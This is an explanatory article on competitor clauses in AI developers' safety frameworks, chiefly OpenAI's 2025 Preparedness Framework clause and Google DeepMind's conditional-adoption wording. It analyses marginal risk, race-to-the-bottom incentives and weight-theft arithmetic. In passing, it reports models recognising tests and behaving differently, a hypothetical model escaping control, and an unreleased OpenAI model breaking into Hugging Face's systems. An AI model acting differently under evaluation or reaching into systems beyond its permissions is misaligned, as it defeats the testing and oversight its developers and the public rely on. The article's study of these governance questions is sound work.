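# Competitor clauses in AI developers' safety frameworks

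## How safety frameworks turn a detected danger into action

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others followed. Most frameworks cover the same few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI that acts or conducts AI research with little human involvement. Some also contain competitor clauses, which tie the developer's own protections to the conduct of its rivals. Depending on its wording, a competitor clause can allow a developer to weaken its protections, or never adopt them, because another company has not adopted them.

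Governments helped safety frameworks spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The promise was voluntary, but it made no exception for competitors' actions.

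Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. The newest survey, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute issued in July, covered nine leading companies. It found frameworks at five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and none at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. A developer looking for a less careful rival will therefore find capable companies that have published no framework.

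Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose it, and the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois (Ziosi et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

### From a described threat to a delayed release

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers face an unusual difficulty because they have to prepare for abilities that no model yet has. Developers therefore write down a condition and a response in advance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, then the developer adds stronger security, deployment limits and real-time monitoring. The case of biological weapons illustrates each step.

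Developers begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. For example, someone with a little scientific training might want to make a known pathogen and spread it. Published papers would not be enough, because laboratory work goes wrong in ways they rarely cover. A model that could diagnose each failure and suggest a fix would remove that obstacle. Meta, for instance, describes small groups of low or moderate skill becoming able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. Testers who have such an account know to worry more about a model that can troubleshoot experiments than about one that can recite a textbook.

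The next step is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set it at meaningful help that lets a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological threat. OpenAI defined "meaningful" relative to the tools available in 2021, so later releases by rivals do not change the threshold. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that rises whenever somebody publishes something useful to an attacker. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead required its model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That test measures how well the model refuses, but reveals little about what the model could do for a user who gets round the refusals.

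Then the developer tests the model. Exam-style questions are cheap to run and give a rough idea of its dangerous capabilities. Uplift trials cost more but come closer to measuring whether the model would help someone cause harm. In these trials, researchers compare novices who attempt relevant tasks with the model's help to novices who attempt them without it. METR reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a novice trial, tests of whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory biology.

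A weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities can make it seem safer than it is, yet only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release (Bengio et al., 2026).

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below the thresholds that mark actual danger, so that a model getting close to one triggers a warning before the next round of tests.

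Someone must then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the evidence is seldom conclusive. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models and could not rule out that they might help people create biological weapons. All three treated this doubt as reason enough to act, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Who decides can matter as much as the evidence. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group for such questions, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

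When a model crosses a threshold, the framework calls for safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without filters. Others apply to ordinary use and include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering dangerous questions and answers, checking users' identities, and monitoring accounts. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. At "High", the novice case, the company must have misuse safeguards in place before release and suitable security during development. At "Critical", where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

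If the safeguards are not ready, the developer waits. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The earlier steps take staff time and computing power, but a company that waits can lose its place in the market, and the pressure to make an exception because of rivals is strongest at this step.

It is unclear how firmly these frameworks bind developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers' frameworks, found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Developers also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from 2026.

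### What an early warning is worth

Early detection means finding a dangerous capability or behaviour before it has caused severe harm. Suppose testers discover in March that a model due out in June can coach a novice through making a pathogen. The company then has three months to build filters, secure the weights and, if necessary, delay the release. But if it would release the model in June with the same protections whatever the testers found, an attacker would get the same help as if nobody had run the test.

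The company could still use what it learned to warn a government or the people who prepare for epidemics, but the benefit would depend on what they do with the warning. Some reviewers who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute made a related complaint, that "detection is not prevention," about research into monitoring models' reasoning and inner workings.

The biological tests of 2025 are the best evidence that detection can work as intended, since three competing companies found a possible danger and strengthened their protections. This shows that developers will add safeguards they are able to build. But because the companies also released the models, it remains unclear how long any of them would hold back a finished model while a rival sold a similar one.

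### Two companies with the same dangerous model

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that can give a novice the same help with the same weapon, and each can turn on filters that block nearly all of that help. The invented figures below give the chance that somebody carries out an attack with help from either model within a year.

| | B's filters on | B's filters off |
|---|---|---|
| **A's filters on** | 0.1% | 2.0% |
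| **A's filters off** | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Absolute risk is the total risk of severe harm from a model, regardless of what other models exist. For A's model without filters, it is about 2 percent. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already create. Switching off A's filters adds 1.9 percentage points if B's filters are on, but only 0.1 if B's are already off, because anyone A's filters would block could use B's model instead.

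Marginal risk is useful to know. If A's filters would prevent almost nothing, that matters when A decides whether to pay for them, and Bengio and colleagues (2026) note that some companies describe the risk they will accept in these terms. But when several companies use this measure at once, their figures can leave out most of the combined increase in danger. With both sets of filters off, A and B can each correctly say that it adds only 0.1 points. Yet the danger is 2.0 points higher than it would be with both sets on, and 1.8 of those points appear in neither company's account.

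Marginal risk can also change while the model stays the same. If B turns its filters back on, the marginal risk of A's unfiltered model immediately rises from 0.1 to 1.9 points, so a company that relies on marginal risk would have to keep checking on its rivals long after its own release. The example also assumes that the two models offer the same help. Real models differ in skill, price and how easily users can defeat their filters, and a small difference in skill may determine whether a novice succeeds.

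Filters cost money to run, annoy legitimate biologists by refusing harmless questions, and may delay A's release while customers sign with B. A bears all of these burdens, but everyone an attack might have reached benefits, including B's staff and customers. If B doesn't use filters, though, A's filters bring hardly any benefit. B faces the same choice, so the two companies may both prefer that both use filters and still leave them off. This is a collective action problem, because a developer that waits bears the burden of waiting alone, while the danger depends on what all developers do. It becomes a race to the bottom when each company's cut in protection gives the next company a reason to cut its own.

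Developers' recent statements about pausing fit this pattern and differ widely from the Seoul wording. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute's survey notes that each statement depended on several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that outsiders could verify. No company committed to pausing first. The survey also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, some citing conditions about competitors.

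### Three forms of competitor clause

Competitor clauses are attempts to manage this problem. They come in three forms, which are easy to confuse because all three mention rivals and safeguards together.

One form of competitor clause permits a company to lower its safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a clause of this kind, with conditions attached. If company B releases a model as dangerous as company A's without comparable protection, A may reduce its own safeguards, such as filters. The trigger is what must be true of B before A can do this, and the floor is the minimum protection A must keep afterwards. Without a floor, A could drop to B's level of protection, while with a high floor, the change might do little more than spare A's users some inconvenience.

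A developer can also refuse to adopt safeguards alone. Here A describes the filters that the danger calls for but commits to installing them only if other companies do so too. A therefore has no filters until its rivals behave well, whereas under a permission it keeps them until a rival behaves badly. The difference is greatest early on, when A is ahead and nobody else has a model that can help the novice. A company with a permission must then protect its model in full, because no rival has done anything that would allow it to drop its filters. A company that refuses to act alone can release the only dangerous model in the world without the filters it recommended, and the marginal risk is then as large as the absolute risk.

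The remaining form is a promise to match careful rivals. If B installs filters or delays a release, A will do the same. This creates a duty that a refusal to act alone may not, because such a refusal doesn't necessarily commit a company to act once others have. A promise to match can only raise protection, but it has no effect while everyone is careless. If A and B have made no other promise and both start with their filters off, both can keep their word indefinitely without installing anything.

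A developer can combine these, keeping some safeguards in all circumstances and making others depend on rivals. In every version, someone has to establish what the rivals are doing. A can buy access to B's model and try to defeat its filters, but it cannot easily inspect B's security or learn what B's own tests found. Where the clause is a permission, A also has a conflict of interest, because it judges whether B's protections fall short and saves money if they do.

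## OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals without comparable safeguards

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards when another developer has a highly dangerous model and protects it less well than OpenAI has promised to protect its own. OpenAI may do this only in the same area of danger, and only after rigorously confirming the facts. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that comparison.

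OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that accelerates AI research. Safeguards for a model at the High level must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, so its instruction in all three areas was to halt further development until it had.

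The clause applies separately to each risk area. If a rival releases an unprotected model that can help people make pathogens, OpenAI may reconsider its biological safeguards but not its cyber ones. Whether it may also reconsider a halt at the Critical level is debatable. On a broad reading it may, because the clause covers the level of safeguards OpenAI requires, and OpenAI listed the halt among its "safeguard guidelines". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, read it this way and reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. On a narrower reading, the clause does not cover the halt, because OpenAI has to set a standard for Critical models before it can lower one.

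### What counts as a careless rival

OpenAI's clause covers a rival that may "develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability. The change log at the back of the framework and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the new version, mention only release. Under the clause's wording, a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house could count as a trigger. But attackers couldn't use that model unless somebody stole it, so OpenAI would have little reason to loosen the filters on its own public product.

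According to the change log, the clause applies only if OpenAI "would assess" the rival's system as High or Critical. The rival's own claims about its model's capabilities or safety therefore don't determine whether the clause applies.

The word "comparable" is harder to define. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that its protections against misuse are good enough: users cannot get the dangerous help at all, monitors catch abusers before they do serious damage, or only trustworthy people have access. A rival might sell an unfiltered model to a few hundred vetted laboratories while OpenAI serves the general public through strong filters. To compare the two, somebody would have to estimate how much harm each company's safeguards fail to prevent, and OpenAI offers no method for doing so.

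The standard for comparison is also vague. The clause compares the rival's protections with those OpenAI has "committed to", and for a High model it has promised to minimise the risk sufficiently. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls this standard "super vague" and says that sufficient minimisation would be the right goal at any level of danger.

A single developer without comparable safeguards is enough to trigger the clause, even if every other developer has them. The clause also doesn't require the rival's model and OpenAI's to be at the same capability level. Read literally, it could let OpenAI weaken the safeguards on a Critical cyber model in response to a rival's High cyber model, unless OpenAI concluded that the change would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

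### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI's clause uses "we" without specifying who decides, so the framework's general rules apply. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. They also appoint the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

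Stein-Perlman advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do what its leadership wants, and doubts that the group, the committee or the board would object successfully. It has also become less certain who would do the groundwork. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

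That groundwork would be difficult even for a well-staffed team. When OpenAI tests its own models, it uses a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools, to see what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It can do much the same with a rival's model if the rival has published the weights, since anyone can download them and train away the model's refusals.

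When a rival offers its model only as an online service, OpenAI has to test the model with the rival's filters in place. If the model gives no dangerous help, it may lack the capability, or the filters may be working. If testers do get dangerous help, they learn that the capability exists and that the filters can fail, but not that the filters are worse than OpenAI's, which clever users can sometimes defeat too. A fair test would run the same attacks against both companies' products with the same effort.

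"Rigorously" implies a high bar, but OpenAI's framework sets no procedure for meeting it. It doesn't require a minimum number of tests, a deadline or an outside laboratory. OpenAI's staff must write a capabilities report and a safeguards report for the company's own releases, but the framework doesn't call for an equivalent report on the rival whose conduct would justify a reduction.

### Limits on the reduction

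After confirming the facts, OpenAI must judge that lower safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This condition is the most important because it is the only one about danger to the public, and it also depends the most on judgement.

In the example of companies A and B, which have the same dangerous model, A's decision to switch off its filters after B did so added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If an attack would cause $200 billion of damage, near the bottom of what OpenAI counts as severe, the added risk amounts to an expected loss of $200 million a year. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is meaningful or negligible next to the danger B has already created, and the framework contains no figure that would settle it. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve developers, including OpenAI,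 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

OpenAI also did not specify the starting point for measuring added risk. The natural reading is that it would measure from the level of risk after the rival's release, when the danger is already high. But a second reduction in safeguards, a year later, could then be measured from the level left by the first, so each increase might look too small to matter even if the total was significant.

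The argument works best for misuse, because an attacker blocked from one model can use another. It works badly where the model itself causes the harm. Suppose developers A and B each have a model with an independent 1 percent chance per year of escaping control and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1.99 percent. Without A's model it would be 1 percent, so A's model adds 0.99 points, almost as much as it would if B's model did not exist.

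The clause applies to more than misuse filters. When OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability internally at large scale, the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The clause doesn't exempt these safeguards from reduction. An honest estimate of overall risk should nearly always rule out reducing them, but OpenAI could have removed the doubt by limiting the clause to misuse.

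If OpenAI reduces its safeguards under this clause, it must still keep them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", but the clause sets no absolute minimum. For example, if a rival's filters stop 10 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99 percent, OpenAI could lower its rate to 11 percent and still be more protective. If the rival has published its weights with no protection, almost any filter would meet this requirement.

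The estimate of overall risk is supposed to prevent a drop like that, but a rival with no safeguards weakens both limits. It lowers the floor and makes OpenAI's own filters look less useful, since attackers already have an alternative. The clause therefore restrains OpenAI least when the rival has no safeguards.

Comparing safeguards can also mislead because High is a wide band, and OpenAI's model might be considerably more capable than the rival's even if both are rated High. The more capable model could then allow more harm, even if its filters are slightly better than the rival's weak ones. OpenAI would still meet the floor, and only a sound estimate of overall risk would stop it from relaxing its safeguards.

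Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, because they can see whether OpenAI has made a statement. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would "first" confirm the change in the risk landscape and acknowledge the adjustment, which suggests that it would tell the public before reducing safeguards. The framework doesn't specify this order, so OpenAI could arguably comply by publishing a notice after it had reduced its safeguards. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to name the rival or say which safeguards it has reduced.

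OpenAI has a decent reason to withhold some details. If it said publicly that a particular rival's model can help build a weapon and that the model's filters are easy to beat, attackers would know which model to use. But without the name and the details, readers have to trust OpenAI that the trigger was met.

The duty to "share information to validate this claim" is hard to meet for the same reason. To check that OpenAI remains more protective than the rival, an outsider needs evidence about both companies. OpenAI can describe its own safeguards and publish what it found when it attacked the rival's, but it can't give outsiders access to the rival's records. It didn't say whether it would share the information with the public, a government or selected experts. Under the framework, outsiders test safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

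Developers' disclosure habits at the time were not encouraging. In the same week that it published the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that developers were launching models well before publishing the documents they had promised, or without them.

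Finally, the clause sets no end date for a reduction in safeguards. If the rival repairs its filters a month later, the original justification disappears, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its own. Under the framework's general rules, a new model or a significant change to an existing one might prompt a fresh review, but a rival's improvement isn't a listed trigger.

### Rivals' models in an ordinary release decision

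OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Before OpenAI releases a highly capable model, its staff compile a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, considering the report, the model's capabilities, the threat model and "the baseline risk from other deployments". For the baseline, OpenAI looks at other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of those models' safeguards.

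Suppose OpenAI has a new High model whose filters stop 90 percent of dangerous requests, and the group would normally want 99. Several similar models with poor protection are already on sale. The group could reason that answers to the requests the filters miss would give attackers almost nothing they can't get elsewhere, and conclude that 90 percent is sufficient for this release. On that view OpenAI has met its requirement, not lowered it, because other companies' releases changed how much protection counts as enough.

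If OpenAI weakens its safeguards without invoking the clause, the clause's conditions do not apply. OpenAI would not have to confirm anything rigorously, since "any public evidence" about rivals' protections would be enough. It also would not have to announce an adjustment or remain more protective than its rivals.

The framework doesn't direct the group to reason like this. A high baseline can also justify more caution. If rivals' models have already helped attackers complete the early stages of a weapons project, OpenAI's model might need to supply only the missing step. The clause should also arguably govern every reduction that OpenAI makes because of rivals, since its conditions would otherwise be pointless. OpenAI didn't explain how the two provisions fit together. Its change log lists the focus on marginal risk, "including the context of other systems available on the market", in the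 same item as the plan for responding to a careless rival.

Outsiders would struggle to tell which route OpenAI had taken. For major releases, it promises to publish its reasons for the release decision and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards. It may summarise or redact these disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. Readers might therefore notice that the safeguards were weaker than those for the previous release without learning that rivals' models were the reason.

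The provision also removes some of the stability that OpenAI's biological threshold gains from its fixed 2021 baseline. A rival's release can still affect how strong a model's safeguards are after it crosses the threshold, and those safeguards determine whether a novice receives help from the model.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI argues that a rival that releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards may significantly raise the baseline risk in the world, limiting how much OpenAI can reduce that risk with its own safeguards. This is correct for misuse. OpenAI presents its duty to stay more protective than the rival as a defence against a race to the bottom, and in the change log it expresses the hope of "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry". It also points to what society would lose through needless restrictions, writing in its announcement that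 some of AI's most transformative benefits come from the same capabilities it tracks as dangerous.

It is less obvious how a permission to weaken safeguards would reinforce good practice. One could argue that it deters carelessness, because a rival that skipped safeguards to attract customers would soon lose its advantage when OpenAI loosened its own restrictions. The public acknowledgement might also embarrass the rival. OpenAI didn't make this argument, and it would have force only if rivals believed that OpenAI would quickly weaken its safeguards in response. A careful confirmation process makes that less likely.

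The first critics saw the clause as giving in to competition. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Both comments appeared below a single sentence from OpenAI's announcement, which said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. The article left out the conditions that followed, and neither man discussed them in his published remarks.

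Their suspicion is reasonable, but under the clause's conditions a company can lower its safeguards towards a careless rival's level, not below it, so the clause doesn't allow a company to start a race. Whether it would intensify an existing race depends mostly on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was happy overall to see an update, which he said OpenAI was not strictly obliged to make.

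Although Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, he compared the old framework with the new one and concluded that the section on marginal risk was good. He doesn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective than the other developer, but he thinks a promise to say so publicly and share supporting information is better than no promise. He also thinks the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are.

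The best case for the clause is probably that it lets a company be candid about weakening its protections. A company under heavy pressure may weaken them whatever its framework contains, and without an official way to do so, it has reason to hide the change or reinterpret an old promise to fit its new conduct. But managers will also weaken protections sooner if doing so is easier, and the candour depends on OpenAI using the clause rather than taking a generous view of baseline risk in an ordinary review.

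OpenAI's record gives some support to Stein-Perlman's distrust. In the old framework, OpenAI committed to having qualified, independent third parties audit its evaluations and safeguards. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored this commitment, and the new version replaces it with outside testing at the company's discretion. He calls this weaker but more honest. He thinks the framework as a whole is too loose to constrain OpenAI much. If so, the clause can't make much difference either way.

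In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), six researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score they recorded the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

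The researchers found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. They also objected to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in descriptions of major decisions. OpenAI's clause is similarly loose, since the company "could adjust accordingly" if it assesses that the added risk is not meaningful. The researchers scored what companies had written, not how they behaved, and acknowledged that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their warning about collective weakening is a sound inference from the frameworks' wording, but they did not observe such weakening.

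### The clause in 2026

It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. To use it properly, the company would have to acknowledge doing so publicly, but a reduction through the baseline-risk provision might leave no public trace.

The clause came closest to being tested in August 2026. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that a separate model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI slowing its work and adding protections, and doesn't mention rivals' safeguards or any adjustment because of them. OpenAI therefore didn't publicly rely on the clause to explain its response, at a time when it had much to lose from delay. This is some evidence of restraint, though it comes from a single episode.

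OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said it was making the change because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

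The rewrite was already later than OpenAI had expected. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model but still linked to the 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework by then, though it had not promised to, because the 2025 version contains no finished standard for protecting a Critical model.

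OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify such practices but did not make clear whether this would replace the Preparedness Framework or sit beside it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described the company's safeguards from training to release. As far as is publicly known, the April 2025 clause still stands, and OpenAI has not announced whether it will keep it.

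In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers many of the same dangers, and its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The passages on accepting risk and choosing safeguards contain no exception for cases where a rival lacks comparable safeguards, although OpenAI may consider market analyses and experience with other released models when it assesses risk.

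OpenAI wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. If OpenAI invoked the clause, it would presumably have to show that the weaker safeguards still kept the risk acceptable under the governance framework. That could be a stricter test than comparing itself with a rival, depending on how OpenAI defines "acceptable".

The plan to extend the framework further into training also matters for the clause's future. A rival's unprotected product may weaken the case for OpenAI's public filters, since attackers can switch to it, but it doesn't reduce the need to contain models that could break out of OpenAI's own research systems, as the one that reached Hugging Face did. If the new version keeps the clause and sets stricter rules for training, OpenAI will have to decide whether a competitor's conduct can ever justify relaxing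 those rules.

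## Google DeepMind's condition that the industry adopt similar protections

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower safeguards it has already promised. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, gave itself more discretion in February 2025, when it wrote that whether it adopted the protections in its framework at all might depend on what other developers did. In September 2025 it deleted that sentence but kept the argument behind it, and added rules under which rivals' weak security can justify weaker security at Google.

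### How the wording changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) contained no condition about other companies. If a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. The framework described several levels of security but didn't yet match them to particular dangers. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique, pointed out that the framework often used the word "aim" but never "commit".

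Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) partly filled that gap by recommending a level of security for the model's weights at each misuse threshold. The levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company advertised "stronger security protocols".

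Google DeepMind introduced the condition in the same version, writing that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It called the safety of frontier AI a global public good and argued that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. It described these safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively".

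Google DeepMind's argument for the condition concerns "certain mitigations", but the condition covers all "the protocols described in this Framework", including the tests for dangerous capabilities. A test keeps its value even when a rival runs none, because the developer still learns what its own model can do. Google DeepMind probably didn't intend to make its testing conditional, but the wording allows it.

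Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) dropped both the "may depend" sentence and the description of the safeguards as collective recommendations. It kept the claim that adopting the safeguards would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". A company can believe this claim about the safeguards' effectiveness and still adopt them alone. Google DeepMind appears not to have explained these deletions publicly, and version 3.0 lists the earlier versions without describing what changed.

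Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) repeats that passage almost word for word. Rijo (2026) reported in September, in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, that version 3.1 was still the newest edition, and Google DeepMind appears not to have published another by early December.

| Version | Adoption by other developers | When Google may apply less security than it recommends |
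|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | No condition | No recommended levels for particular dangers yet |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Google's own adoption "may depend" on it | For example, if similar, widely available models have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Needed for the safeguards to work, but no longer a condition | For example, if similar public models have weaker security, or if Google matches the security of similar models |
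| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, but with a higher recommended level for misuse |

The last column shows that version 3.0 made rivals' conduct a factor again. Under version 2.0, Google could reconsider a security level if comparable models had been widely available without demonstrably contributing to severe risks, which is at least some evidence about danger. Under version 3.0, Google can do so if comparable public models "have weaker security applied", because securing one more model then adds little benefit. Google could therefore cite a rival's weakly secured model even if that model had already helped an attacker, which version 2.0 would not have allowed.

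Versions 3.0 and 3.1 also let Google treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Google DeepMind didn't specify whether it means the best-protected of those models, the average or the least protected. If two companies used this test, each could call its security adequate because it matched the other's, even if both were weak.

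### Why it is looser than a permission to relax

Before OpenAI lowers a safeguard under its clause, it must confirm the facts about a rival, announce the change and stay more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 condition included no similar requirements. The company didn't specify which organisations were "relevant", how many of them had to act, how similar their protocols had to be or who would check.

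Version 2.0 also set no minimum protections that Google DeepMind would implement regardless of what other companies did. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of three companies' frameworks, fairly concluded that it was unclear which parts of that version the company would implement unconditionally. But in October 2025 the comparison still described the February text, which was out of date on this point. It also overstated the condition by saying that the company would implement some parts only if other laboratories did, when Google DeepMind had written "may".

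Google DeepMind promised little disclosure. It aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a threshold and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. A missing safeguard might well create such a risk, but the company didn't promise to tell the public or to explain that it was waiting for competitors.

Timing matters more than any of these gaps. When a framework lets a developer relax an existing safeguard, somebody has to decide to remove it, and staff or customers may notice. Under Google DeepMind's condition, Google might never put the safeguard in place, even for the first model that can help a novice make a pathogen, so outsiders would see no reduction.

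The condition was also very hard to satisfy. Some leading companies still had no safety framework in July 2026, so a developer that waited for all of them would by then have waited well over a year. The condition was hard to reconcile with the unconditional Seoul commitments, which Google had signed.

There is no public sign that Google DeepMind ever withheld a safeguard on these grounds. In 2025 it strengthened its protections when it could not rule out that a model would help with biological weapons, even though protections varied widely across the industry. The sentence is probably best read as a warning that the company might not bear large costs alone.

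### How far the theft argument goes

The case for universal adoption is strongest for model-weight security, because a thief who wants a dangerous model needs only one copy and will take it from the company with the weakest security.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each faces an independent 20 percent chance that somebody steals its weights. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If one developer spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 2 percent, the combined risk falls only to 21.6 percent, because the other developer's risk is still 20 percent. If both cut their risk to 2 percent, the combined risk falls to about 4 percent.

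The benefit of acting alone shrinks as the number of careless developers grows. With five equally capable models at 20 percent each, the chance of at least one theft is about 67 percent, and one developer's effort reduces it to about 60 percent. Thieves also adapt, and if those targeting the careful developer in the two-developer case turn to the other company and raise its chance of theft from 20 to 30 percent, the chance of at least one theft is 31.4 percent and most of the benefit is lost. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, stealing the guarded one gives an attacker nothing new.

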